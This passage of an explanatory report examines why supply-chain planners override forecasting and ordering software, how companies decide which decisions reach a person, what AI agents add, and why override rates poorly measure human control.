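People with the final say did better than both the formula and the language model, partly because they noticed lost shipments that the model missed. Baek and colleagues estimate that at least 30 to 60 percent of players, depending on the product, did better with the AI's advice than either they or the AI would have done alone.

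The game's conditions favored people more than a real warehouse's would. Players learned the full demand even when they ran out of stock, so they could see exactly how many sales they had lost by ordering too little. The formula started with only five past demand figures, while a real system might have years of them, and stronger language models have come out since. As the last row of the table shows, players who could only offer guidance every four periods scored no better than the language model and formula working without a person, which should concern companies that plan to keep people as occasional supervisors.

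## Why planners override more or less often

Override rates ranged from 8 to 92 percent in the 2006 study of three manufacturers and a retailer. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) repeats an example of a consumer electronics company that gave its experts software for managing stock. A year later, the experts were overriding more than 80 percent of its recommendations. Distrust, which managers often blame for rates that high, is one cause, but the rate also depends on how many decisions people face, what appears on their screens and who judges their work.

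### Algorithm aversion

Researchers call this distrust algorithm aversion. In the best-known experiments, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published in 2015, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it afterwards, even when it was more accurate than a human forecaster. The same researchers later found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its output, even slightly. Companies may therefore have to accept some overrides to get people to use the software at all.

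By contrast, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite several experiments in which people preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's, sometimes even when the algorithm was wrong. The evidence on uncertainty also conflicts. Dietvorst and Bharti found that aversion to algorithms grows as outcomes become harder to predict, but the store managers in *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* followed the software more closely when demand was hard to forecast.

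Much of the later research examines why the same people override more in one situation than in another, rather than whether they simply dislike algorithms. Simple dislike would keep override rates high however good the software became. INFORMS's *Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* reflects this change. Only two of its 39 articles include aversion to algorithms in their titles, and another is about designing recommendations for people who may not follow them.

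### Accuracy and the AI label

Planners respond to the quality of the software. McKinley and colleagues ran two laboratory experiments and studied about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. People cut forecasts that were too high and raised those that were too low, and they made smaller changes as the software improved.

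In a laboratory experiment, McKinley, Brau and Aloysius told people that a forecast came from AI or from an ordinary model while keeping its accuracy the same. They report that the label made no significant difference by itself, but when the forecasts were poor, people made larger corrections if they believed the forecasts came from AI. Aloysius thinks people expect more of AI, so its mistakes disappoint them more.

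At the retailer, users made larger changes to the AI system's forecasts than to the old model's, which the laboratory results alone wouldn't predict. But the retailer had changed the model as well as the label, and its planners had practice correcting only the old model. Brau, one of the researchers, warns that a company's planning process settles over time and that introducing AI can upset it. A rise in overrides just after a company installs an AI system is therefore weak evidence that the new forecasts are worse.

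McKinley and colleagues measured the size of the changes, so their findings don't show whether people also overrode the software less often.

### Workload and display at Zara

Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, makes one manager in each country responsible for clearance prices. Every week the manager sets a price for each category, a group of products that share one price. Software recommends the prices that should bring in the most revenue, and the manager can overrule it. In a pilot, the software raised clearance revenue by almost 6 percent. Yet in the winter sale of 2010, managers in countries where Zara owns the shops accepted only 61 percent of its recommendations, and managers at franchise companies accepted 46.4 percent.

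The managers earned more when revenue was higher, so misaligned pay doesn't explain this. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca attribute many of the overrides to habit. As they had before the software arrived, managers cut a price when the stock looked likely to outlast the sale, or when they wanted to merge two categories and have one fewer price to set. For each extra week that a category's stock would last, managers were about one percentage point more likely to override the recommended price, and when they did, they usually chose a lower one.

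A heavier workload had opposite effects on own-store and franchise managers. Each additional category within a type of clothing, such as women's basic shirts, made own-store managers 2.6 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation and franchise managers 1.5 points less likely. On average, own-store managers overrode 39 percent of recommendations and franchise managers 54 percent. If the effects held steady over five extra categories, own-store managers would override more often than franchise managers, at 52 percent compared with 46 percent.

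The franchise effect is only weakly significant, and the researchers can only suggest why the groups differed. The own-store managers all worked at headquarters in Spain, where colleagues could compare them, so they may have felt a need to prove themselves when the task got harder. Franchise managers worked separately at their own companies and may have thought the software was meant for complicated cases. Other research that Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite also found that busy workers rely more on an algorithm. A company that gives each planner twice as many SKUs therefore can't assume that its override rate will fall, and a lower rate wouldn't necessarily mean better forecasts.

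Zara then added a revenue score to the managers' screens in summer 2011. The score compares the revenue from the sale with the value of the initial stock at its regular prices. Adding it had no significant effect on how often managers accepted the recommendations. A year later, Zara put the manager's own score from the previous year beside the current one, and acceptance among franchise managers rose by about 9.5 points relative to own-store managers. The software still calculated prices the same way, but managers could now tell whether a score of, say, 40 was good.

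Zara made both changes in every country at once, so this wasn't a randomised experiment. The researchers used own-store managers as the comparison group because they had helped to design the new screens and already followed the software more often. Acceptance rose by 15.3 points in the quarter of franchise managers who had followed the software least, and fell by 4.7 points in the quarter who had followed it most. Some of that pattern would probably have appeared without the new display, because people with unusually high or low rates in one period tend to move back towards the average in the next.

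A clearer display doesn't always reduce harmful overrides. Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, had people recruited online adjust forecasts of Walmart's sales on one of three screens. The first showed only the forecast. The second also showed its parts, including the trend, the weekly and yearly cycles and the effect of special events. People who used it made fewer harmful adjustments. The third let people change each part separately, and it led to the most damaging adjustments. Participants were most satisfied with the first screen, so a company that chose software by asking planners which version they liked might pick one that encourages bad overrides.

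### Software that predicts overrides

An override rate can also fall because the software has learned to do what people would have done. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, studied this in Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm tells workers which items to pack, in what order and in what size of box. Workers departed from the instructions for 5.8 percent of packages. Imdahl (2023), in *Human-AI Interaction in Supply Chain Decision-Making*, reports that about three quarters of those changes were to a larger box, and that the changes made packing take about 50 percent longer.

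Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons for the changes. Sometimes workers knew something the algorithm didn't and had a better solution. Other times the instructions were too complex to follow exactly, or workers didn't want to follow them. According to Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, packages with many items or unusual shapes led to this second kind of change.

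The researchers trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and changed the algorithm to prescribe the larger box for those packages from the start. They assigned orders at random to the new algorithm or the old one. Among the packages the model flagged, the new algorithm reduced the rate of switching to a larger box from 29.5 to 23.8 percent, and the average packing time by 4.5 percent. Miller reports that Alibaba could save more than $2.6 million a year, because the time saved is worth more than the extra cardboard.

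The overall override rate must have fallen much less than the drop from 29.5 to 23.8 percent suggests. Workers moved about 4.4 percent of all packages to a larger box, which is three quarters of the 5.8 percent they overrode. Even if the model had picked out all of those packages, it can't have picked out more than about 15 percent of all packages, because the rate among the ones it picked out was 29.5 percent. A fall of 5.7 points on 15 percent of packages would lower the overall rate by less than one point, from 5.8 percent to about 5 percent at the lowest, assuming the packages in the experiment resembled the earlier ones.

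In one sense, the workers' influence on the packing grew while the number of recorded overrides fell. Their habits now affected the instruction for every package of the kind they used to change, including packages handled by colleagues who would have managed with the small box. The workers could still switch boxes, too.

The same could happen at the coffee wholesaler. If the planner always adds 100 jars to the order before a bank holiday, software trained on her edits will soon propose the higher quantity. Her overrides will disappear from the log, even though every bank-holiday order will still reflect her past judgment. The software will keep adding the jars after the reason for them has gone, perhaps because a big customer has started closing on bank holidays. She will be less likely to notice, because she no longer has to decide each time whether the extra jars make sense.

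Software that copies planners' habits also copies their mistakes. Alibaba could justify larger boxes because it could measure the packing time they saved. If a wholesaler's planners are too optimistic about promotions, software that copies them would have the same bias, and the falling override rate would look like growing trust.

### Attention and over-reliance

Planners may also override less because they have stopped checking. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested this by hiring 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, the first 12 for practice. The recruiters had to decide which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. Dell'Acqua knew the right answers because the applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills. Some recruiters had no AI advice. Others had a tool that was right about 75 percent of the time,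 85 percent of the time, or always, and they knew which they had.

Recruiters with the 85 percent tool followed its advice more often than those with the 75 percent tool. Those with the 75 percent tool spent more time on each application than any other group, including the recruiters who had no help. On average, they judged the applicants slightly better than those with the 85 percent tool.

Dell'Acqua explains this with a model in which a person checks the software's advice only if the chance of an error is greater than the cost of checking, as a share of the value of a correct decision. Suppose checking always reveals the right answer and costs the coffee planner a tenth of the value of a correct order. If the software gets 20 orders in 100 wrong, she checks them all, and every order is right. If a better version gets 5 in 100 wrong, she checks none, and five wrong orders go out. In the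 full model, the chance of error varies from case to case, and more accurate software increases the number of cases that seem too safe to check. Decisions get worse as the software improves, until it is so accurate that checking hardly matters.

The wholesaler may still gain from the better version. For every 100 orders, the checks in the first case cost as much as ten correct orders are worth, while the mistakes in the second cost as much as only five. Less checking is a problem mainly when a mistake hurts the company much more than it hurts the planner, which is often the case because she doesn't pay for unsold coffee.

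In this model, algorithm aversion improves decisions because a person who underrates the software checks more. That result depends on the assumption that checking always produces the right answer. Demand planners are far less reliable, since Fildes and colleagues found that overrides improved the forecasts for only just over half of SKUs.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, drew a very different lesson from the experiment by working out the recruiters' accuracy from Dell'Acqua's results:

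| Advice | Accuracy of the tool alone | Accuracy of recruiters with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% |
| 75 percent tool | 75% | 75.4% |
| 85 percent tool | 85% | 74.4% |

Recruiters with the better tool did about ten points worse than the tool would have done without them. Collins concludes that companies should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. The two groups of recruiters differed by only one point, and the difference was clearly significant only on a second measure that also accounted for their confidence.

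The table also shows that the recruiters with the 85 percent tool sometimes overruled it. Each decision was yes or no, so overruling the tool made either a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. For their accuracy to fall more than ten points below the tool's, they must have overruled it on at least a tenth of the applications and been wrong more often than right when they did. They therefore relied on the tool too much in some cases and too little in others, which can't be seen from an override rate.

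Collins also doubts that the tool's accuracy caused the difference. The instructions for the better tool said that it had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while those for the other said "well" and "some". He suspects that the difference in accuracy between the groups wouldn't replicate, but is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort, which matter most for override rates. McKinley and colleagues found that people changed forecasts less as the software improved. They may have noticed the improvement, or they may have stopped looking so closely.

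Experience also mattered. More experienced recruiters did better than the others with the 75 percent tool and worse with the more accurate ones. Dell'Acqua suggests that they were more likely to think for themselves, which is useful only if the software often needs correcting. A study that Feddersen cites found that demand forecasters' tendency to adjust depended on their experience in the current job and on their personality, including how much they seek out challenges. A company's override rate may therefore change simply because it has replaced half its planning team.

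### Learning whether the software was right

Watching the results can fail to correct a planner's excessive trust or distrust. Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan explain why in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* In their model, a decision-maker, such as a doctor, supervises a machine that recommends whether to perform a biopsy. She finds out whether the machine was right only if she performs the biopsy.

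De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that such a person may never learn whether the machine makes better decisions. She can keep overruling it regularly forever, without either ignoring it or fully accepting it. She can also come to believe that the machine is better when it isn't. ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where both researchers work, stresses that people who systematically overrule a machine aren't necessarily averse to algorithms. Their working conditions may prevent them from learning whether it decides better than they do.

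A similar problem arises when a planner decides whether to stock a product. Say the wholesaler's software recommends 40 new coffees, and the planner accepts 25 and rejects 15. Of the 25, 20 sell well, so she concludes that the software is right four times out of five. If 12 of the 15 she rejected would also have sold well, most of her overrides were mistakes. If only two would have sold well, she was right to reject nearly all of them. She sees the same sales figures in both cases, so she has no more reason to change her habits in one than in the other.

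The merchants at the American car-parts chain had the reverse problem. The software flagged parts for removal, and the merchants found out whether a flagged part would sell only if they overrode the software and kept it. Overrides that turned out well were therefore easy to remember, but nobody could tell which of the removed parts the merchants should have kept.

Demand forecasts are easier to learn from because sales figures arrive whether or not the planner changed the software's number. The main obstacle, as the 2007 survey of forecasters showed, is that many companies never check whether the changes helped.

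### Reputation and supervisors

A planner who knows the software is usually right may still override it because other people are judging her. Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, models workers who forecast an uncertain outcome using an algorithm's signal and their own private information. Observers judge a worker's ability partly by whether she follows the algorithm. A worker who always follows it may seem to have nothing to add, so she has a reason to override it even when she expects it to be right.

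Feddersen's review of earlier research describes similar motives in companies. Managers may adjust a forecast to show that they have reviewed it, or to appear competent, especially where nobody tracks whether the changes helped. They may also want to keep up their forecasting skills in case the software fails. Colleagues can encourage adjustments too. In one experiment, people preferred forecasts that a person had adjusted, particularly if they came with an explanation.

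Departments have their own reasons to change a forecast. Feddersen lists several tactics that other researchers have seen in companies, including sandbagging and hedging. A sales team that is sandbagging forecasts low so that it can beat the figure, while one that is hedging forecasts high to make sure it has enough stock. Better software wouldn't remove either motive, so overrides of this kind could continue at the same rate after an upgrade.

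Supervisors could correct some of this if they could tell good overrides from bad ones. Khosrowabadi and colleagues tested whether they can in two experiments, where supervisors chose between an AI system's forecast and a planner's revision of it. In the first, they told supervisors the average likelihood that a planner's adjustment would improve the forecast. The supervisors were too optimistic about the adjustments and also anchored on that average. If 45 percent of changes help, and the gains and losses are about equal in size, a supervisor who knows nothing else should choose the AI's forecast every time.

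In the second experiment, the researchers gave separate probabilities according to the direction and size of the change. A supervisor who knows that large cuts usually help and small increases usually don't can accept the cuts and refuse the increases. Making the probabilities differ more had no significant effect by itself, but when they differed widely, supervisors used the guidance more if it was more detailed.

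The experiments tested supervisors, not planners, but a planner will probably notice which of her changes her supervisor accepts. If he accepts nearly all of them, she has little reason to make fewer. If he keeps restoring the AI's figure, she may stop making changes or instead raise the safety stock, for which he has no second version to choose.

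## How companies choose which decisions a planner sees

Most planners can't review everything the planning system produces, so companies set rules for which forecasts and orders the software releases automatically and which wait for a person. These rules affect the override rate before the planner forms any view of the software. The simplest rules are fixed limits set by hand. Others use a model trained on planners' past decisions.

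### Tolerance bands and value limits

A tolerance band is a range within which software approves a forecast automatically. Oracle's *Alert Thresholds Task*, part of a guide to its forecasting software for retailers, describes how the software compares each new forecast with recent sales, the last approved forecast, or last year's sales. In the guide's example, the software approves the forecast if the gap is no more than 10 percent. Otherwise, it withholds approval and alerts the planner. SAP also uses 10 percent in an example about customers who change the quantities on a delivery schedule.

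Oracle's software can also skip products that sell less than one unit a week in a shop, because alerts about slow sellers would overwhelm the planner. Another of its alerts flags forecasts that have recently been inaccurate. It allows an error of 40 percent on fast sellers, 100 percent on medium ones and 10,000 percent on the slowest, so in practice it never flags the slowest.

The width of the band largely determines the review share. Suppose the coffee wholesaler forecasts 1,000 products, and the weekly forecast changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 percent. A 10 percent band would flag about 210 forecasts a week, and a 20 percent band about 12. Widening the band would cut the review share from 21 percent to 1 percent without any change to the software or the planner.

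Tolerance bands flag forecasts that depart from the past, which aren't always the wrong ones. At the start of May the software forecast June sales of 850 jars, and a month later it raised the figure to 900. A 10 percent band would have approved this 6 percent change, although shops went on to buy 1,250 jars. The forecast changed so little because the software had no data on the half-price offer. To correct it, the planner would have had to open the forecast without an alert.

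Companies can filter orders by value instead. SAP's *Release Profile* describes limits on an order's quantity, its purchase value (quantity times price) or its sales value. A company can also require a person to release every order for certain products, such as new or hard-to-forecast ones. If a proposed order breaks any of these conditions, the software holds it for the planner.

Suppose a jar costs the wholesaler £3 and the limit is £2,000. The order for 750 jars, worth £2,250, goes to the planner, although a meeting has already discussed the forecast behind it. The 450 jars that the software would have proposed from its own forecast are worth £1,350, so they would go out without a planner seeing them. A minimum value might catch some orders that are too small. But the software would also have ordered four days later, and a minimum wouldn't have solved that problem, because a release check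 can't examine an order that the software hasn't proposed.

Some rules depend on facts about the product. SAP's *DRP Approval Rules*, written for companies that distribute spare parts, lists more than a dozen. The software asks for approval if a part is new or recalled, if its delivery is due while the supplier is shut, or if someone has marked its stock record as inaccurate. The last rule would help with broken or stolen jars that the system still counts as stock, if someone has noticed the problem. The software can also ask for approval when an order the planner has edited exceeds a limit on quantity or value. Companies can switch off any of these rules.

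Held orders and other warnings appear in a worklist, which SAP's *Replenishment Workbench* describes as a place to check and correct results before they go to purchasing. According to SAP's *Exceptions*, a warning from the release check lasts until someone releases the order, but one from the automatic replenishment run lasts only until a planner confirms it or the next run begins, so it can expire unread. A worklist may therefore shrink because planners have dealt with the warnings or because the warnings have lapsed. SAP's newer planning product also offers alerts that use machine learning to find unusual cases, so users needn't choose every limit themselves.

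### Bounds on the software's output

An alert makes the order wait for a person. A company can instead set a bound, which replaces an extreme figure with the highest or lowest one it will accept and lets the process continue. Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, analysed when this helps. With a cap, the rule is:

final decision = the smaller of the algorithm's figure and the human's cap

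In one example, pricing software recommends that a petrol station charge $5.10 a gallon. The station around the corner charges $4.80, so the manager won't go above $5.00. The manager charges $5.00 in this case and follows the software whenever it recommends a lower price.

A cap above the best price can't do harm, because it only reduces prices that were too high, but a cap below the best price also cuts prices that were right. A good algorithm with plenty of data comes close to the best price, so a cap above that price almost never takes effect, while a cap below it does damage nearly every time. Chen and colleagues prove that, as a result, a fixed human bound usually adds nothing to an algorithm that keeps improving with more data.

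They also identify three situations in which a bound can help no matter how much data there is. The algorithm may lack information that the manager has, such as a rival's price. It may assume the wrong relationship, for example that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. Or its data may contain errors. They worked out the conditions for these cases using linear regression, which is much simpler than most current forecasting software.

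If someone at the wholesaler records May's coffee sales as 11,000 jars instead of 1,100, exponential smoothing gives a June forecast of 0.2 × 11,000 + 0.8 × 850, or 2,880 jars. A cap of 2,000 would reduce the error, but the forecast would still be more than twice the correct figure of 900. An alert would give the planner a chance to find and correct the mistyped figure, if she had time to look. The cap needs nobody's attention, so a company might sensibly use both. Like a changed safety stock, though, a cap affects orders without counting as an override.

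### Predicting where a planner will help

Fixed limits pick out unusual or expensive outputs, but a planner may have nothing useful to add to them. Companies can instead use their records to predict where a planner's changes will help. Baker (2021), in *Maximizing Forecast Value Added through Machine Learning and "Nudges"*, used a classifier to predict whether a proposed override would make a forecast more accurate. The paper sets a minimum level of forecast value added for an override to count as useful, and recommends nudges, which are prompts that steer planners without forbidding anything.

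Van Hove (2024), in *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting*, sees little need for planners to touch minor products, or major ones that are easy to forecast. When planners do change the software's forecast, he suggests two nudges, one to reconsider whether to make the change and another to reconsider its size. He would also show them which influences produced the forecast. Van Hove works for Aera Technology, which helps companies automate such decisions, and his article describes a design without testing it.

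Nudges still require the planner to open the forecast, whereas automating a decision does not. *Targeted Automation and Sustaining Human-AI Learning* (Imdahl, Schmidt and Hoberg, 2025) uses four years of procurement orders from a large manufacturer of materials handling equipment, where software recommended orders and planners could adjust them. The researchers trained a series of machine learning models to predict which recommendations a planner would improve, so that the company could automate the rest.

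The models predict which orders a planner will improve. A model that predicted which orders she would change, like the one in Alibaba's warehouses, would also send her the orders she habitually makes worse.

The company then needs a threshold, the probability of improvement above which an order goes to a planner. Imdahl sets out the costs in slides on an earlier version of the study. Let *p* be the value of an improvement, *c* the cost of the planner's time for one order, and *s* the average cost of a non-improvement, which is small if she usually leaves such orders alone. If the probability of improvement is *q*, a review is worth *q* × *p* − (1 − *q*) × *s* − *c*. Reviewing therefore pays when:

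*q* > (*s* + *c*) ÷ (*p* + *s*)

Suppose improving an order is worth £50, each review costs £1 of the planner's time, and a review that doesn't improve the order costs another 50p on average. The planner should then see any order that she has more than about a 3 percent chance of improving (1.50 ÷ 50.50). If an improvement were worth only £10, the threshold would be about 14 percent, and she would see far fewer orders. Imdahl and colleagues compare this choice to the newsvendor problem, a textbook model in which a seller decides how many newspapers to stock by weighing the cost of unsold copies against the profit lost by running out.

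The method automated around 84 percent of the recommendations and kept three times more of the planners' improvements than random automation, which would have kept about 16 percent. If "three times more" means three times as many, the method kept about 48 percent, so the company would lose roughly half of the improvements, but its planners would have much less work. The company would also avoid many planner changes that made orders worse, which the threshold takes into account.

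### What automation does to the override rate

The 2023 slides have enough figures to show what such a filter does to the override rate. Planners had adjusted 3.5 percent of all orders. The model automated more than 70 percent of orders, and planners adjusted 5.9 percent of the remainder. Of those adjustments, 47 percent were improvements. The slides also give a figure of 40 percent for the original adjustments, which probably means the share that were improvements. Per 1,000 orders, with exactly 70 percent automated, that gives:

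| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that planners review | 1,000 | 300 |
| Orders they change | 35 | about 18 |
| Changes that improve the order | 14 | about 8 |
| Changes that don't | 21 | about 9 |
| Override rate among reviewed orders | 3.5% | 5.9% |
| Override rate among all orders | 3.5% | 1.8% |

The override rate rose by about two thirds as a share of the orders that planners reviewed, but fell by half as a share of all orders. Both changes could have happened without planners changing their opinion of the software.

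For every 1,000 orders, the company gives up about 6 improvements, saves 700 reviews and avoids about 12 changes that did no good. Whether this is a gain depends on the value of the 6 improvements. If one of them would have prevented a stoppage on the assembly line, it could outweigh all the benefits, so the company should estimate *p* separately for critical parts. The figures are also based on how planners behaved when they reviewed every order. With only 300 to review, they might examine each one more closely and find more to correct.

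### Keeping the model supplied with examples

The model learns from orders that planners have seen, because only those show whether a person would have improved them. After automation, 300 of every 1,000 orders give the model new examples, and these contain about 8 improvements instead of 14. All 300 are also orders that the model had already rated as worth a planner's time.

If the supplier of a cheap bolt starts delivering late, planners who still see the bolt orders will begin to order earlier, and at the next retraining the model will learn that these orders now need attention. If the company has automated the orders, no planner changes them, so the training data contain nothing new about bolts and the model continues to classify the orders as safe.

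Imdahl and colleagues respond by including the value of learning when they choose the threshold, so the company sends some orders to planners partly to collect data. In the simplified example, if each review also produced learning worth 50p, the threshold would fall from about 3 percent to 2 percent. In their tests, the models kept their predictive performance over time despite the missing examples and substantial changes in the data.

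A company could also send planners a random sample of the orders it would otherwise automate. This would reveal a problem like the late bolts, but slowly. In the 2023 figures, planners would have improved about 6 of the 700 automated orders. If the company issued 1,000 orders a month and planners checked a random 14 of the automated ones, they would find one to improve about once every eight months.

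The results come from one manufacturer, whose planners seldom made adjustments. The food company in the 2006 study, where people changed 92 percent of forecasts, would have many more examples to learn from. It would also face a harder decision about what to automate, because its staff were used to changing nearly every forecast.

### How far companies say they have gone

Companies and advisers often describe their goal as touchless planning, but they mean different things by it. Van Hove describes the food company Kraft Heinz's Low Touch Forecast measure, the percentage of software forecasts that nobody adjusted by hand. Like any touchless rate that counts only changes, it leaves out the review share. Van Hove wants companies to maximise this percentage. Planners could raise it by improving the software or by ignoring its mistakes, so Kraft Heinz's practice of using forecast value added to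 decide which forecasts to leave alone is an important safeguard.

Gartner describes touchless forecasting as removing the need for frequent manual inputs and regular human interventions, so people can still intervene occasionally. In September 2025 it said adoption was still limited. Two months later, Gartner (2025) placed autonomous planning past the peak of its "hype cycle", a chart of how expectations of a technology rise and fall, and advised companies to fully automate only tasks where people add little value.

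Gartner predicts that 70 percent of large organisations will use AI-based forecasting in 2030. Gibson reports that Gartner also expects only 5 percent of large organisations with some planning automation to make at least a tenth of their planning decisions autonomously that year. The predictions are compatible because the first is about which tool produces the forecast and the second is about who makes the decision. If AI forecasts all of the wholesaler's products and the planner approves every order, the wholesaler has adopted AI forecasting but makes no ordering decisions autonomously.

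The second prediction also depends on what counts as a planning decision, which Gibson's article doesn't define. Suppose a company places 50,000 replenishment orders a year and its software releases 40,000 of them without a person. If every order counts as a decision, the software makes about 80 percent of them. If the company instead counts kinds of decision, and replenishment is one of 20, the software makes at most 5 percent. Gartner considers replenishment and order prioritisation easier to automate than warehouse network design or stock level policy, so a count by kind could stay low even at a company that automates nearly all its orders.

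Gartner's *Preparing Supply Chain Planners for the AI-Enabled Future* (2026) reports that 84 percent of chief supply chain officers expect the autonomous decisions of AI agents to affect less than 10 percent of the cost of goods sold. Gartner takes this to mean that most planning decisions will still involve planners, but that doesn't follow, because a value limit releases the cheap orders and holds the expensive ones. If the wholesaler's software released 700 of its 1,000 monthly proposals, worth £250 each on average, it would make 70 percent of the decisions but handle only £175,000, less than 9 percent of the month's £2 million.

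Gartner's prediction about disruptions is harder to reconcile with the 5 percent. In March, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2031 companies would resolve 60 percent of supply chain disruptions without human intervention, although it said that for now they should restrict full automation to low-risk decisions. Both could be right if most disruptions are small, such as a late delivery that software can rebook, or if automation spreads very quickly after 2030. Otherwise at least one is probably wrong. These forecasts come from a firm that sells advice on buying such technology, and they are weaker evidence than a company's order log.

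In a Gartner survey of 243 senior leaders in late 2025, 83 percent said their organisations had spent at least $3 million on automating supply chain planning. In another Gartner survey, of 140 senior supply chain leaders in November 2025, only 17 percent of organisations were pursuing an immediate redesign of their processes (Gartner, 2026). *Supply chain AI readiness lags behind widespread ambitions* (Singsit, 2026) likewise reports that ambitions for autonomous AI far exceed readiness and that trust is a major obstacle.

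*AI drives supply chain headcount down* (Gibson, 2026) reports Gartner's finding that nearly half of supply chains had cut staff over two years, mainly because of AI, by an average of 10.5 percent. Two thirds of leaders said the cuts fell mostly on entry-level jobs. If a planning team shrinks by that much and the number of alerts stays the same, each remaining planner has about 12 percent more alerts to review. A company might widen its tolerance bands to compensate, which would reduce the review share even if the software had not improved. It would also have fewer junior staff learning to recognise a bad forecast.

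### AI agents that revise forecasts

AI agents may take over some of the work that filters leave to planners. Gartner (2025) predicted that half of cross-functional supply chain software would use agents to carry out decisions autonomously by 2030. Gartner (2026) predicted that 60 percent of enterprises using supply chain software would have adopted agent features by 2030, up from 5 percent in 2025, and that companies would deploy these features more slowly than vendors released them.

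*Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, by researchers at the travel company Trip.com, shows how an agent can revise forecasts in place of a planner. A forecasting model called TimesFM produces the baseline from past sales. A language model then looks up holidays, earlier sales and notes on its own past mistakes, and revises the forecast. It can only multiply, add to or limit the forecast over a range of dates, or replace the figures for particular days, and it can't alter past sales or the baseline. The log records the reason, evidence and a confidence score for each revision.

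One revision concerned ticket sales on a Chinese air route at New Year 2026. The agent found that sales on 1 January 2025 were 808 on the study's scale, compared with 1,337 on the next working day. It therefore multiplied the baseline for the first two days of January 2026 by the ratio of the two, 0.60.

The researchers tested the agent on the same route over 23 days in February, including the Spring Festival, when sales drop sharply. These were the mean percentage errors:

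| | All 23 days | Holiday only |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM, the baseline | 131% | 263% |
| Prophet, a standard model given the holiday dates | 83% | 156% |
| TimesFM with the agent's revisions | 22% | 33% |

The agent's forecast value added over the 23 days was about 109 points, far more than planners achieved in any of the company studies. But TimesFM had almost completely missed the Spring Festival, which comes every year, so the agent had a very poor forecast to correct. For the holiday itself, the agent used daily sales from the previous Spring Festival, so a simple rule that copied last year's holiday might have done about as well. The researchers didn't test such a rule or compare the agent with a human planner.

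Over a longer period of 126 days with four holidays, the agent reduced the percentage error from 38 to 19 percent, but its error in tickets was slightly larger than Prophet's. The test of whether it learns from its mistakes covered only two weeks. With access to its notes, the agent did slightly worse in the first week and better in the second.

Companies could use an agent's confidence scores to filter its revisions, for example by releasing those above 0.7 and sending the rest to a planner. The scores in the study don't yet support that. In the 126-day test, the agent gave 0.7 to its revisions for New Year, the Qingming festival and Labour Day, but the errors over those holidays were 5, 29 and 12 percent. Three cases are too few to judge the scores, so a company would need to check them against actual sales over many events before relying on them.

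In these tests, the agent used only calendars and past sales as evidence. It lacked the kind of knowledge the planner had, that the supermarket chain's last offer sold less than promised, although the design allows for expert feedback and news of promotions. The researchers suggest requiring users to approve revisions with a large effect, which amounts to a value limit on the agent.

The speed of agents may make such limits more important. Gieger and Metzger write that agents can detect a disruption, choose a response and carry it out in minutes, a process that once took days. Planners can't review decisions that quickly, so the company has to choose in advance which ones the agent must hold for approval.

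## What override figures reveal about delegation

A company whose software releases most orders can still report an override rate, and its managers or auditors may read that rate as a measure of how much people decide. Four quantities determine it:

r = s × [e × h + (1 − e) × f]

Here *r* is the override rate across all outputs, *s* is the share of outputs that planners review, and *e* is the share that are wrong. Among the outputs they review, planners correct a share *h* of the wrong ones, called the catch rate, and needlessly change a share *f* of the correct ones. Nearly every forecast misses by a few jars, so the company has to decide which misses count as wrong, perhaps only those of more than 30 percent.

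Here are two firms with the same override rate and no needless overrides:

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Review share | 100% | 20% |
| Share of outputs that are wrong | 2.5% | 20% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 50% |
| **Override rate** | **2%** | **2%** |
| Wrong outputs per 1,000 | 25 | 200 |
| Corrected | 20 | 20 |
| Missed | 5 | 180 |

Firm B's planners open 200 of every 1,000 outputs. Of those, 40 are wrong, and the planners correct 20. The other 20 go out, along with 160 wrong outputs that nobody opened. When planners make no needless changes, the share of outputs that go out wrong is *e* − *r*, where *e* is the software's error rate and *r* is the override rate. The override rate is therefore of little use without an estimate of *e*.

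The chance that a wrong output gets corrected, *s* × *h*, is a reasonable measure of control. It is 80 percent at Firm A and 10 percent at Firm B. Delegation depends more on the review share, so two firms can correct errors equally often and delegate different amounts. Suppose Firm C has software as accurate as Firm A's and a filter that sends planners 20 percent of the outputs, including every wrong one. If the planners catch 80 percent of the errors, Firm C has the same 2 percent override rate as Firm A and also misses 5 errors per 1,000 outputs, although 80 percent of its outputs are used without review. The formula assumes that errors are equally common in reviewed and unreviewed outputs, so for Firm C the error rate has to be that of the reviewed outputs, 12.5 percent. No real filter is that good, and the one that Imdahl and colleagues tested kept roughly half of the planners' improvements.

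Needless changes make override rates even harder to interpret. Planners who read all 1,000 of Firm A's outputs, missed all 25 errors and changed 20 correct figures would also have an override rate of 2 percent.

A high override rate is more informative about how much people review than a low one, because people can't override more outputs than they review. The food company whose staff changed 92 percent of forecasts left at most 8 percent entirely to the software, unless some changes were bulk edits. With a rate of 2 percent, staff could have reviewed anywhere from 2 to 100 percent of the forecasts.

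### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a boss has the right to choose a project and a subordinate proposes one. The boss can put effort into learning which project suits her best. If she succeeds, which happens with probability *E*, she picks it. Otherwise she approves the proposal, because some alternatives would be disastrous and she doesn't know which.

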